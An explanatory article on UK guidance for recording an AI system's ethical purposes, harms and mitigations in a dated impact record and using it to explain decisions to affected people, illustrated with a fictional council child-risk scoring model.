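# Recording an AI project's ethical purposes and impacts, and using the record to explain mitigations to the people affected

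## What the record is for and where the idea came from

An impact record is a dated document kept by a team that builds or uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system for decisions about people. In it, the team records what the system is for, whom it might harm and what the team is doing to prevent that harm. The team starts the record before building anything and updates it during development and use, adding any harms it did not foresee. In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator and its national institute for AI issued guidance asking organisations to keep such a record and to draw on it when they explain themselves to the people their decisions affect.

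Suppose a family asks its local council for respite care for a disabled son. A statistical model, which the council's supplier built from several years of earlier requests, gives the case a low priority score. A social worker sees the score next to the file, and the council turns the family down. The parents write back to ask why, and what the council had done to stop its software from harming families like theirs.

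A council officer can explain the refusal from the case file, which contains the score, the facts that lowered it and the social worker's own judgement. The file doesn't show what the council did to prevent wrong refusals. To explain that, the officer needs a record made earlier, probably a year or more before the family applied. Someone needed to ask then what would happen to a child whose needs the model underrated, and write down the answer and what the council did about it. The council might, for example, have ruled that a low score can never close a case by itself, or started a monthly check of refusals. Without that record, the officer can only piece together an account afterwards or offer general assurances.

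The son is the decision recipient, the person about whom the council made its AI-assisted decision. His parents and sisters are also affected people, since they too go without the respite. The rule about low scores is a mitigation, meaning a measure that makes a harm less likely, less severe or easier to put right. The rule and the monthly check will still miss some children, and the harm that the council expects even with its measures in place is the residual harm.

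These parents at least know that a model played a part. Many people in their position do not, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee also warned that gaps in regulation will leave some people without redress.

### From an industry review to a fourth principle

The guidance began as part of a plan for economic growth. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review on growing the UK's AI industry. To support the uptake of AI, they recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, develop a framework for explaining "processes, services and decisions delivered by AI". In April 2018 the government's AI Sector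 Deal, a package of support for the industry, gave the two bodies the job of writing the guidance (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *What explaining AI means for your organisation*). Hall and Pesenti proposed explanation mainly as a way to help adoption, rather than to help people harmed by a decision. The same emphasis is still present in Hackston (2021), *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*, an ICO blog post that opens with an estimate that AI could add between 10 and 22 per cent to UK GDP by 2030 and argues that the benefits depend on people trusting organisations to use their information fairly.

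The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's collaboration first produced *Project ExplAIn* (2019), an interim report on research with members of the public and industry. According to a lawyers' summary, Open Legal Blog Archive's *ICO's Interim Report on Explaining AI* (2019), the conclusions were that no single way of explaining suits every case, boards have to back the effort, and organisations would benefit from a standard way of assigning responsibility for it. At that point the two bodies planned to base the guidance on the principles of transparency, context and accountability, but not reflection on impacts.

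National Technology News' *ICO Alan Turing Institute AI Guidance Consultation* reported that a public consultation on the first draft ran until 24 January 2020. The final text, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, came out that May with a fourth principle, "reflect on impacts". The impact record is based on this principle, which was therefore added late in the project, sometime in the eleven months after the interim report.

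The consultation also exposed a weakness that bears on the family's letter. According to the ICO's summary of the replies, several respondents objected that the draft guidance was written for the organisations that give explanations and offered nothing from the standpoint of the decision recipient. Others wanted templates, including one for documenting the whole process. The Alan Turing Institute does have a template for the impact record, the stakeholder impact assessment (SIA). The objection about standpoint still mostly holds, because the ICO and the institute wrote the three parts of the final guidance for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers, not for people such as the parents.

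### The four principles, and what "reflect on impacts" asks of a team

The ICO's *The principles to follow* sets out four principles, including these three. "Be transparent" means making the use of AI obvious, telling people about a decision before making it, and giving them a truthful and meaningful explanation of it. "Be accountable" means putting named people in charge of explanation, giving the public a capable person to contact if they want to query or contest a decision, and keeping evidence of the system's design choices. "Consider context" means fitting the model and the explanation to the setting, the stakes and the person.

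Transparency and accountability are named after principles in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law that the UK kept in its own version, and the ICO presents them as extensions of duties that organisations already have. "Reflect on impacts" is not named after a GDPR principle. A council that hides its use of personal data breaks the law, whereas failing to consider its model's ethical purpose is, in the first instance, a departure from good practice, though other legal duties may cover some of the same ground.

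The ICO's reason for this fourth principle is that nobody can hold software to account for the consequences of its use. AI systems take over tasks that used to need the judgement of responsible people, and so become "trustees of human decision-making". The people who build and deploy them therefore have to think about the consequences and be able to show that they did.

Under the principle, the team starts by asking and answering questions about the project's ethical purposes and objectives. During development and implementation, it reconsiders the impacts it identified at the start and documents any new ones, along with any mitigations it adopts for them. The organisation then uses this record to tell decision recipients which impacts it identified and how it reduced harmful effects as far as it could.

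The council's answer to the opening question, about the model's purpose, affects which outcomes count as failures. If the purpose is to reach the children in greatest need sooner, the system fails when it underrates a child who is then refused help. If the purpose is to hold down spending, the same refusal may count as success. A team that has not settled the purpose in writing cannot say later which outcomes it should have guarded against. The team adds later entries as it learns from testing and using the model. Testing might reveal that the model scores families too low when they have had little earlier contact with social services, because it has little data on them. Six months into use, a manager might notice that social workers have begun to skim the low-scoring files. Neither problem was visible on the first day, so a team that writes its record once and never updates it will miss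 both.

The ICO describes the purpose of this work in two ways that are in tension. It first says that reflecting on impacts helps an organisation explain to the people affected that "the use of AI will not harm or impair their wellbeing". A few lines later, the aim is to explain which impacts the team found and how far it reduced them. The promise of no harm may be false for a family that has just lost its respite care. Only the second explanation can always be supported by an honest record, because it leaves room for residual harm and for admitting that a mitigation did not work.

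What should a team look for when it reflects? The ICO gives it two lists of aims. For individuals, the team should think about how to build and use the system so that it:

- protects people's physical, emotional and mental integrity;
- leaves them able to make free and informed decisions about their lives, and to speak for themselves;
- supports them in flourishing according to plans of their own;
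- preserves a private life, out of reach of the technology's effects;
- keeps them able to contribute to their social groups and community.

For wider society, the aims are:

- human connection and social cohesion;
- diversity, participation and a sincere hearing for every voice;
- equal treatment and social equity, with AI as a support for fair treatment under the law;
- innovation that serves the wellbeing of as many people as possible;
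- attention to effects on people elsewhere in the world, on the biosphere and on future generations.

The lists are broad, which helps at the start of a project, when the likely mistake is to think only about accuracy and cost. They help less when the aims conflict. The council could probably improve its scores for families it knows little about by collecting more data on them, but that would intrude on their privacy. The ICO does not rank the aims or say how much of one a team may trade for another, so the team has to make that judgement itself. The record can preserve the judgement and the reasons for it, so that somebody outside the team can disagree with them.

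### Two sides of an explanation

An explanation to the family has two sides, which the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* calls process-based and outcome-based. The process-based side covers how the organisation designed, tested and governed the system, and the outcome-based side covers what happened in one person's case and why. The officer who opens the son's case file is preparing the outcome-based side, while the impact record mostly supplies material for the process-based side. Neither can replace the other, because even a full account of the council's monthly checks would not tell the parents why their son's score was low, and a full account of the score would not tell them whether anyone had ever worried about children like him.

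The guidance names six types of explanation: rationale (the reasons for a decision), responsibility (who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review), data (what information went into the decision), fairness (what the organisation did to avoid bias), safety and performance (how accurate and reliable the system is) and impact (how the organisation considered, reduced and monitored effects on individuals and society, and what the decision means for its recipient). The ICO links "reflect on impacts" to the last three. It gives teams four questions on fairness, such as whether the system's outputs have discriminatory effects, and four on safety and performance, such as whether the system stays dependable when conditions change, but only one on impact: whether the team has sufficiently considered the wellbeing of individuals and communities from start to finish. This may be because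 wellbeing, unlike fairness and accuracy, largely lacks established tests. The team therefore has the least guidance on impact, the part of the record closest to the family's complaint.

### Documents that look similar

The impact record overlaps with several documents that organisations already produce about risky systems. European and UK law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Public bodies use an equality impact assessment to work out how a policy or service will affect groups that equality law protects, such as disabled people or ethnic minorities. A model card is a short sheet in which developers describe a trained model's intended uses and measured performance. In an audit, someone, often an outsider, examines a system or the organisation behind it against a standard.

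The council could hold all four documents and still have no ongoing record of why it wanted the model, what it feared, and what it learned once the model affected real families. A well-kept DPIA with a wider set of questions could fill this gap, so the council doesn't necessarily need a fifth document. Kazim, analysing the ICO's separate guidance on auditing AI, expected DPIAs, audits and impact assessments to merge in the longer term. "Impact record" describes a function more than a form, so a document can serve as one if it has dates and covers purposes, harms and mitigations, and if somebody keeps it up to date.

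### The standing of the guidance

An organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring the 2020 guidance. The ICO's *The basics of explaining AI* describes it as practical guidance on good practice and states that it is not a statutory code under the Data Protection Act 2018. Courts must take a statutory data protection code into account in relevant cases, and the regulator must have regard to it when enforcing the law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The parents could quote "reflect on impacts" to the council, but courts and the regulator would not have these duties towards the guidance.

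The guidance is also becoming outdated. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute have displayed a notice on the guidance saying it is under review and may change. The Act's data protection provisions are now in force, so anyone who uses the passages on legal duties has to check them against the new law. The fourth principle is probably less affected, since it was never based on a particular provision.

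No replacement for the 2020 guidance on explanation had appeared by mid-November 2026. In the summer, the ICO's list of technology guidance in preparation, *Technology*, included an update on automated decision-making, due in winter 2026, but no new version of the guidance on explanation. In October the ICO was still naming the 2020 text among the existing guidance it builds on, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

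Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a weightier document, a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which Arnold & Porter expect in 2027. It is not yet known whether the code will include "reflect on impacts". The Information Commission, which replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, will write the code. The Commission has the same role and powers as the ICO, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

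Until then, the case for keeping an impact record rests largely on whether it works, and the guidance assumes two things about that. The first is that a team that writes down a harm will do something about it. The council's staff could fill in the record conscientiously and still deploy the same model they would have deployed without it. The second is that people benefit from hearing about mitigations. Reading about the monthly checks might give the parents grounds for an appeal, or the letter might change nothing for them. Both assumptions need to be tested against evidence.

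## How a team makes the record and keeps it current

The SIA, The Alan Turing Institute's template for an impact record, is a list of questions in three parts. A team answers the first part while it designs the system, the second once it has trained and tested the model, and the third repeatedly while the system is in use. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) print the whole template in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, a workbook for civil servants. Each part begins with boxes for the date, the team members who took part and the outsiders they consulted, so a later reader can see when the team knew something and whom it had asked.

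An example makes the questions easier to follow. David Leslie and Morgan Briggs of The Alan Turing Institute invented one in 2021 for a workbook on the guidance that the institute and the ICO had issued the year before. In their fictional case, a local authority with more than 100,000 households with dependent children wants to identify children at risk. Demand for children's social care has risen faster than budgets. The team chooses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a family and converts the total into a probability. The facts include the parents' income, ages, education and jobs, earlier referrals to social services, criminal records, drug treatment, domestic abuse and public benefits. In this model, "at risk" means only that the council took the child into care within six months of a referral.

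### Design: the tool, the target and the people

Leslie and colleagues start with whether to build a model at all. The team compares a model with its existing tools and processes, and considers users' needs, the state of the data, the money and staff time available, and whether AI suits the policy problem and the settings where people will use it. It also checks the human rights practices of every business in the supply chain.

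The fictional authority should find the question about data hard to answer. It collected information with no method or stated purpose, and staff kept it in separate databases and spreadsheets with many gaps. The team filled the gaps with averages, so a family whose income nobody recorded appears in the data as having an average income. An honest team might decide to spend the money on better record-keeping and return to the model in two years. The template allows that conclusion, but Leslie and colleagues set no threshold at which a team must reach it.

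The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has a similar list, called the "zero questions", which usefully includes marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to a process that already has risks. Social workers misjudge families without software too, so the fair comparison is between the model and current practice. The Council also suggests returning to the zero questions after planning mitigations, when the team knows more about what making the system safe would require.

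Next, the team has to turn its aim into something a computer can predict, called the target variable. Leslie and colleagues ask whether the definition of this variable is fair, reasonable and widely acceptable, and whether it is a justifiable translation of the project's objective. The fictional model's target is a poor translation of its objective, because the model is meant to find children in danger but is trained to predict a decision that officials made in the past. The training data counts a child in danger as safe if the council left them at home, perhaps because no foster placement was free, and counts a child removed by mistake as having been at risk. Leslie and colleagues note that local authorities adjust their thresholds for social care to demand and resources, and that the results of inspections often influence thresholds too. A model trained on records from a year of tight budgets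 would therefore reproduce that year's threshold.

The team could still reasonably keep the decision to take a child into care as its target if it records how the target differs from the aim and limits what staff may do with the score. Nobody can measure danger to a child directly, and the obvious alternatives, such as confirmed findings of abuse, also depend on what officials noticed and wrote down. A care decision at least has a date and usually follows close scrutiny of the family.

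Most of the questions about impacts on individuals and society rephrase aims from the ICO's two lists as "How, if at all, might the use of your system...?" Leslie and colleagues add rights that are not on those lists, including freedom of thought and of assembly, access to reliable information, due process and an effective remedy. In their template, the privacy question supplements the DPIA, and the questions on equal treatment supplement the equality impact assessment. The same question about discriminatory harassment appears twice, so a team should edit the template before using it. For the children's model, the question about remedies probably deserves the longest answer, because a parent who wants to challenge a removal needs to know that a score played a part in it.

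An almost blank page follows these general questions, where the team lists concerns specific to its field and how it is addressing each one. In the fictional case, the community has already raised several. People fear that the model will reinforce old patterns of discrimination, that the records are too poor to learn from, and that automation will damage the relationship between social workers and families. A team of data scientists working alone might have thought of the first two but missed the third.

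The design phase ends with a check on whether the team has consulted the right outsiders. The team reviews its list of affected groups and checks whether its plans for involving them still match the impacts it has found. It also considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they can see. For example, few of them may ever have had a visit from a social worker. The Ministry of Justice's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025) distinguishes four degrees of involvement: inform, consult, partner and empower. At the lowest degree, inform, the team tells people about its decisions without seeking their input. A record should therefore state each group's degree of involvement as well as its name, because "we engaged parents' groups" could mean that the council sent them a newsletter.

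### Development: comparing the tested model with the first assessment

Once the model is trained, Leslie and colleagues have the team check whether its actual objective, design and test results are still in line with the original assessment, and whether any new concerns about social or ethical harm have come up since. The team then sets dates for a public consultation and for the next re-assessment. Leslie and colleagues give no standard interval and say only that it should be proportional to the scale of the system's potential impact.

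The fictional model tests well. Its precision is 0.86, meaning that about 86 of every 100 children it flagged went into care within six months. Its recall is 0.84, meaning that it flagged about 84 of every 100 children who went into care. These figures aren't enough for the record, because both measure agreement with the council's past decisions. A model that reproduced every one of the council's mistakes would get a perfect score.

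The weights inside the model are more informative. With the other facts about a family held constant, each earlier referral multiplies the odds of a child being "at risk" by about 2.8, and any past use of children's social care multiplies them by about 3.8. Receiving public benefits multiplies them by 1.4. Past domestic abuse multiplies them by 1.002, which is practically no effect. The numbers are invented, but a real team that found such weights would have to ask what its model had picked up, because a history of contact with the council changes the score far more than a history of violence at home.

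A more innocent explanation is that violence often leads to referrals, so the referral count may already contain most of the information about abuse. The team could check by training a version without the referral count and seeing whether the weight on abuse rises. Whatever it finds belongs in the record, because in the design phase the team could only note that the target might measure official attention, and it now has evidence about how much.

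### Deployment: harm, redress and a changing population

After launch, the team begins each re-assessment by reading the latest version of the record and the results of the public consultation. It then considers what it can do about problems that have emerged, whether the system has caused unintended harm and how to reduce and redress it, and whether its maintenance of the model has kept up with changes in the population. Finally, it sets the next dates.

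Redress is easy to neglect, but correcting the model helps only families assessed later. The Council of Europe ranks responses to harm in a "mitigation hierarchy": avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to something like their earlier situation, and compensate them where the other options are neither possible nor effective. The last two become relevant mainly after launch, when the system may already have harmed people. For the children's model, restoring might mean reopening every case in which a social worker relied on a score that the team now knows was wrong.

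The question about the population refers to distributional shift, in which the people a model scores come to differ from the people in its training data. Leslie and colleagues give an example from children's social care. Researchers have found that abuse or neglect is more likely where a parent was in foster care as a child. That pattern depends on foster care having served those parents badly. If the service improves, the pattern weakens, and a model that still relies on it will flag families wrongly. Similarly, if the government redefines the risk that justifies taking a child into care, a model trained under the old definition may work against the reform.

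Retraining fixes some of this. For cases where it can't, Leslie and colleagues include the option of "deprovisioning", or taking the system out of use. The Ministry of Justice's *Deployment Phase Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025) adds a question about whether the team has a fall-back plan if that happens. This matters for a council that bought a model because it was short of staff. If it has since let experienced screeners go, it may have nothing to fall back on, which would make switching the model off impractical.

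### When values conflict

Many entries involve a choice between two worthwhile aims. Leslie and colleagues use the example of a council that could automate its search for building land. Homes would go up sooner, but the council would drop the consultations in which residents talk to its staff and to one another. The government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, gives the example of the conflict the respite-care council faced between treating families fairly and protecting their privacy.

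Leslie and colleagues suggest that a team can approach such choices by comparing consequences and choosing the option that does the most good, or by asking whether some principle rules an option out regardless of the good it would do. Faster housing might outweigh the loss of contact between neighbours under the first approach, but might not under the second. The two approaches clarify what is at stake but don't settle the decision, which Leslie and colleagues leave to discussion among everyone affected, under conditions such as sincerity, equal respect and freedom from pressure. They concede that real discussions often protect the interests of the powerful, and recommend training and technical support for participants who have had less access to them. A parent under investigation by the council would need much more than training and technical support to speak freely at a council meeting.

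The Ministry of Justice's procedure is cruder but leaves a clearer record. In June 2025 the ministry published a framework (Ministry of Justice, 2025) based on five principles: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility. It developed the framework with The Alan Turing Institute, initially for criminal justice. In the ministry's *Design Phase Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025), the team ranks the principles from high to low priority for its own project, records how it reached the ranking, and agrees a short goal for each. A ranking can't decide a particular case. For example, putting fairness above data responsibility doesn't settle whether the children's team should collect ethnicity data on every family or only on a sample. But the ranking does show an outsider what the team cared about most before any results came in.

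The Ministry also encourages teams to agree "red lines" at the start: contexts where nobody should use the system, and data the team will not use. This seems the most practical way to combine the two kinds of reasoning. The children's team could rule that a score is never a reason to remove a child, and then weigh benefits against drawbacks within that limit.

### Grading how serious an impact is

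A diligent team will soon have more impacts on its list than it can deal with at once. The SIA has no scale for ranking them, and this is where the HUDERIA method is most useful. The Council of Europe assesses each impact on four variables:

- scale, or how serious the harm is for those who suffer it;
- scope, which covers how many people it affects, how exposed particular groups are, and for how long;
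- reversibility, or how far people can return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort;
- probability, or how likely the harm is to happen.

Severity is made up of scale, scope and reversibility. The team assesses each of these separately for different groups, because the same event can do more damage to people with fewer means of recovering from it. Scope also includes cumulative effects. For example, one system may flag a family for social care and another may flag the same family for benefit fraud, based on much the same facts.

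The Council leaves it to each team or authority to decide how to combine the variables, whether by calculation, by a matrix or by judgement. Some calculations can rank a rare, severe harm below a common, minor one. Suppose the children's team rates each variable from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst. Wrongly removing a child from home gets 4 for scale, 1 for scope because few children suffer it, 3 for reversibility and 1 for probability. Slow replies to families who write in get 1, 4, 1 and 4. The removal scores 9 and the slow replies 10 if the team adds the ratings, or 12 and 16 if it multiplies them, so either method would have the team deal with the slow replies first.

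The Council recognises the problem in general terms and suggests that any formula for human rights account for grave harms to a few people as well as slight harms to many. A team can do this with a rule that overrides the total, such as sending any impact with the top rating for scale to senior management. It should also write the reason beside each rating.

Grading also lets a team do less work on low-risk systems. The Council wants these systems to leave the process early, so that teams don't have to complete the full assessment for every minor tool. As of the April 2026 edition of its guidance, the Council had not yet produced the detailed resources on roles and on consulting affected people.

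### Fitting the record into an organisation

An SIA can be thorough and still have no effect if nobody outside the project team knows it exists. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, addresses this. According to its scope statement (ISO/IEC, 2025), it covers how and when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and societies, how to document the assessment, and how to connect it to an organisation's existing risk management. It is for organisations that provide or use AI systems as well as those that develop them, so a council that bought its model can't treat the assessment as the supplier's job.

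ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) also covers foreseeable failures and misuse, and measures to address benefits as well as harms. Recording expected benefits makes a team easier to hold to account. If the authority writes in its first entry that the model will bring help to children sooner, it can check a year later whether that has happened. Unlike the Turing and Council of Europe materials, the standard is for sale, which may put off a small charity or a parents' group that wants to see what a good assessment contains.

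The Ministry of Justice's main contribution is to tie the record to particular people and numbers. In its deployment questionnaire, a team answers yes or no, with evidence, on whether an accountable party is watching the key indicators, whether there is a process for intervening when an indicator crosses a preset threshold, and whether someone is tracking performance across demographic groups. The SIA has no thresholds and no separate field for an owner.

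Some of the Ministry's design-phase questions are weaker because they call for promises that no team can honestly make. One is how the model "will be free of any long-term societal risks", and another is whether the project will be free from uses of data that could lead to discrimination. Teams are encouraged to answer such questions with reassurance. A team that borrows from both sets would do better to keep the SIA's wording, "How, if at all, might", because it prompts a list of harms.

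### Three entries from a worked record

The example entries below combine these pieces for the fictional children's model. The target, the weights and the job titles come from the 2021 workbook, and the severity row follows HUDERIA. Everything else, including the dates, the complaints and the launch in January 2026, is made up.

| | 11 February 2025 (design) | 9 September 2025 (development) | 19 May 2026 (deployment) |
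|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | The target measures the council's past decisions to take children into care. The model may give low scores to children in danger and high scores to children who are safe. | Earlier referrals raise the score even if the social worker who visited found nothing wrong. | Parents avoid asking for voluntary support because they believe that contact with the council will count against them. |
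| Who bears it | Children in danger whose families the council hardly knows; families whom it has watched closely. | Families with hostile neighbours or former partners; families in heavily monitored areas. | Families who need early help, above all those with a past referral. |
| Evidence | Definition of the target; changes in the council's care threshold over the training period; concerns from parents' groups. | Each referral multiplies the odds by 2.8. Past domestic abuse has almost no effect. | Eleven complaints since launch. Requests for support fell from 60 a month to 42. A cut in outreach in March may explain part of the fall. |
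| Severity and probability | Scale very high; scope small; hard to reverse; probability unknown before testing. | Scale high; scope moderate; partly reversible; probability high. | Scale moderate; scope wide; reversible if families return soon; probably happening now. |
| Mitigation | Label the output "likelihood of entering care". Never use it as a ground for removal. Social workers write their own assessment before seeing it. | Count only referrals that a social worker confirmed, then retrain and retest. | Stop counting voluntary support as past contact. Tell families about the change. Telephone those who withdrew a request. |
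| Residual harm | Some children in danger will still get low scores, and some staff will trust those scores too much. | Many old files give no outcome, so some unfounded referrals will remain in the count. | Some families will not believe the council. Others have already lost months of help. |
| Owner | Social care expert | Data scientist | Product manager |
| Review date | 9 September 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 18 August 2026 |

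The mitigation in the February entry restricts how staff may use the score but doesn't change the model's target. In the workbook's scenario, which has no such restriction, a probability above 0.5 counts as a finding that the child is at risk and should go into care, and the Smiths lose their child after such a finding. With this target, that reasoning is circular, because the council removes a child on the basis of a prediction that it will. If the team later retrains the model on recent cases, the removal becomes another example of a correct prediction. The rule against using scores as grounds for removal weakens this loop but can't break it completely, because a social worker who has seen a high score may look at the family differently on the next visit.

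The harm in the May entry arises because families heard about the model and changed their behaviour, so nobody could have found it by testing the model on old files. The evidence is mixed because the cut to outreach is a plausible rival explanation, but the team acts before it is certain. That seems right, because the harm takes little effort to reduce and gets harder to reverse with every month that families stay away. The entry also records the rival explanation, so the team will know to investigate it if requests for support do not recover by August.

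Both later mitigations change the model's inputs, so the team has to answer the development-phase questions again for the retrained version. Leslie and colleagues expect teams to move back and forth between phases like this. The team should keep the old entries unchanged and add new ones beneath them. If the data scientist corrected the February entry in September, nobody could tell what the team had believed when it decided to go ahead.

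### What should reopen the record before the next date

A review date reminds a team to check the record, but the events that require an update rarely fall on that date. Leslie and colleagues divide these events into changes that the team makes, such as a new target variable or a more complex algorithm, and changes in the world around the system, such as a new law or a different way of recording data. The Council of Europe adds security weaknesses, integration with other systems and harmful incidents. The law firm CMS, in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, also lists changes in use, data or legal context as reasons to assess again. Three kinds of event are worth a standing rule because a team can easily miss them.

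The most common reason to update the record is probably a new use for the same model. Suppose a manager at the fictional authority has to cut the family support budget and decides to withdraw support workers from the families with the lowest scores. The software has not changed, so no technical check will pick this up. But the February entry assumed that people would use scores to decide whom to visit. Under the new use, a low score takes support away from a family, even when the model has underestimated the danger to a child. The team needs a rule that nobody may use the scores for a new purpose until the owner of the relevant entry has reviewed it.

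Complaints are another reason to reopen the record. Each one tends to look isolated to the officer who answers it, and a pattern appears only when somebody reads them together. In most councils, the complaints office and the data team are in different departments. A threshold of the kind the Ministry of Justice recommends would help, such as a re-assessment after three complaints on the same theme in three months. The number should be low, because parents who fear losing a child have good reason not to complain to the body that could take the child. The team should also watch for signs that people are staying silent, such as the fall in requests for support.

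A supplier can also change a system without the council doing anything. A logistic regression model stays the same until someone retrains it. But suppose the council adds an assistant that summarises case notes for social workers, using a general-purpose language model run by an outside company. When the company replaces the model with a newer version, the summaries become shorter and read better, but they sometimes leave out a parent's account of a disputed referral. Every entry in the record that relied on the social worker's independent judgement is now in doubt, because the social worker is basing that judgement on different summaries.

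The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* recommends that public bodies ask their suppliers about data, accuracy, bias and testing, and update the answers when models, data sets or the interfaces that connect them change significantly. The council can only do this if it hears about the change, so it can require notice in the contract and ask to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. It can also keep a fixed set of past cases, with names removed, and run them through each new version. If the new summaries leave out facts that a social worker would need, the team reopens the record before anyone uses the new version on a live case.

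## How the record is used to explain a decision to the person affected

A team writes its impact record mainly for colleagues and auditors. A parent who asks about a decision needs only a small part of that record, in plainer words, along with facts about their own case that an impact record doesn't contain. The part of the answer that the ICO calls the impact explanation comes most directly from the record.

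### What goes into an impact explanation

For the process, the ICO asks an organisation to describe the effects it considered, how it considered them, what it did to reduce the bad effects and increase the good ones, and how it will monitor and re-assess them while the system is in use. For the outcome, the organisation explains what each possible decision would mean for the person, and may also explain how different behaviour would have led to a better result.

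An officer can explain most of the process from the record, where the team has already listed impacts, people consulted, mitigations and review dates, but has to find out the consequences for the person elsewhere. For example, a mother whose child may go into care wants to know where the child would sleep, when she could visit and how long an assessment takes, and only a social worker can tell her.

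The ICO's list leaves out residual harm, which is probably the most useful part of the record for someone who thinks a decision was wrong. But according to the ICO's *Task 1*, which covers choosing what to explain, a rejected job applicant should learn enough to understand the risks of the employer's system and how the employer mitigated them. The applicant can't understand those risks without also hearing about the ones the employer didn't deal with.

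According to the ICO, the impact explanation has two purposes. The main one is to give people control, because if they know the possible consequences, they can judge whether they want to take part and prepare for the result. The other is to reassure people, who may feel more confident knowing that the organisation took the time to consider and manage the system's effects.

Control makes sense for a job applicant, who can avoid an employer that screens applications by software, but less sense for parents under investigation, who have no choice about taking part. The most they can have is a chance to correct the information about themselves before a model uses it.

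Reassurance is a risky aim because an officer who wants to reassure people will be inclined to leave out whatever might worry them. Elsewhere, the ICO advises organisations to be honest about how AI can go wrong in their sector. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), the Department for Education's advice on children's social care, gives councils the same advice and adds that they may point out that human judgement can be biased too. That point is true and worth including in a public leaflet, but it would sound like an excuse in a letter to parents who have just lost a child.

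### Before the decision or after it

The ICO thinks impact explanations often work best before a decision. This timing fits both purposes of the explanations, because people can still choose whether to take part, and reassurance after the decision would come too late for someone who has just had bad news.

Most of the material for an explanation is ready before the decision. According to the ICO's *Task 6*, which covers how to present an explanation, an organisation can explain its processes, who will be responsible, what data it will use and how the system might affect the person in advance. It must wait until after the decision to explain the reasons for the result and whether the system treated the person fairly and worked properly. In the ICO's example, a hospital uses AI to detect cancer. Before the diagnosis, patients learn who will be responsible for it and how a false alarm could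 affect their mental health. Afterwards, the doctor considers whether the system's output makes sense for that patient.

This order is harder to follow in child protection, where a social worker may visit within hours of a neighbour's call and a personal notice could warn a violent parent. A council can instead publish the general part on its website and in its ordinary letters to families, and withhold the details of a case until after the first visit. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* recommends that councils explain, before deploying a tool, why they are introducing it, what benefits they expect and what protections are in place.

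Early notice also lets people correct mistakes while little depends on them. This is perhaps the best argument for early notice, although the ICO doesn't make it in its advice on timing. A family that knows referrals raise its score can dispute a false referral as soon as it hears of one, possibly years before anyone considers removing a child.

Early notice can also do harm. In the fictional record's May entry, parents stopped asking for voluntary support because they believed contact with the council would count against them. A notice listing past contact as a risk factor would confirm their fear. The council would do better to change the model first and then announce that asking for help no longer raises a family's score.

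### What to take from the fairness and safety explanations

Most parents would also ask whether the council treated them like other families and how often its software is wrong. The fairness explanation covers the first question, and the safety and performance explanation covers the second.

On fairness, the ICO suggests telling people what happened to others like them. An organisation could, for example, run the case again with a different ethnicity or gender and see whether the result changes. This test would be worthless for the fictional children's model, because the model has no input for ethnicity. Changing a family's ethnicity could never change its score, even if the model had learned to penalise things that are more common in some ethnic groups. Comparing outcomes between groups, such as how often the model flagged children who then stayed at home, would be more informative.

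On safety and performance, parents who think the model flagged their child wrongly need to know how often its flags are wrong. The fictional model's precision is 0.86, so about 14 of every 100 children it flagged did not go into care. The council can measure false alarms only in this sense. The share of children the model missed is of little use to these parents.

In one of its examples, the ICO recommends maximising precision to reduce false negatives, but higher precision means fewer false positives, which here are children flagged wrongly. An officer who copied the example into a letter would mistakenly say that the measure reduces the number of children the system misses.

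### Short notice, fuller account, full record

To avoid overwhelming people, the ICO recommends giving the most relevant information first and putting the rest in a second or third layer for anyone who wants it. For an impact record, the first layer could be a letter of about a page, the second a public account of the system, and the third the record itself, including its old entries, with personal and security details removed.

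*Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* gives some idea of the second layer. It describes how the firm Best Practice AI worked with a digital health company and legal experts to respond to the ICO's guidance. They wrote a non-technical statement of why the company uses AI in its symptom checker, how it designed the system, what data it used, and how it handles oversight and bias. Such a statement is the same for every user, so users can't learn from it whether the checker was right about their own symptoms.

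The first layer should depend on what the person is likely to dispute. In the ICO's *Annexe 1*, a fuller version of the cancer example, the hospital first explains the reasons for the result, its impact, who is responsible, and safety and performance, then covers data and fairness. That order may suit a patient looking at a scan with a doctor, but a family that says the council relied on false information needs to see the data first.

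The ICO also wants the explanation to start a conversation with a competent person, so the officer who signs the letter needs to have read the record. It would help to note on the council's copy of the letter which entry in the record supports each statement about the system. If the officer can't find an entry for a statement, they should probably remove that statement.

### The Smith family's score

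The 2021 workbook on the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's guidance describes a fictional family, the Smiths, in enough detail to work through a case. The parents are 41 and 28 and have one child. Neither studied beyond GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. One parent works part-time, the other is unemployed, and the family receives public benefits. They have no history of domestic abuse or drug treatment. One parent has a criminal record from a political demonstration two decades ago. The family has been referred twice to children's social care and worked with the service once, five years ago.

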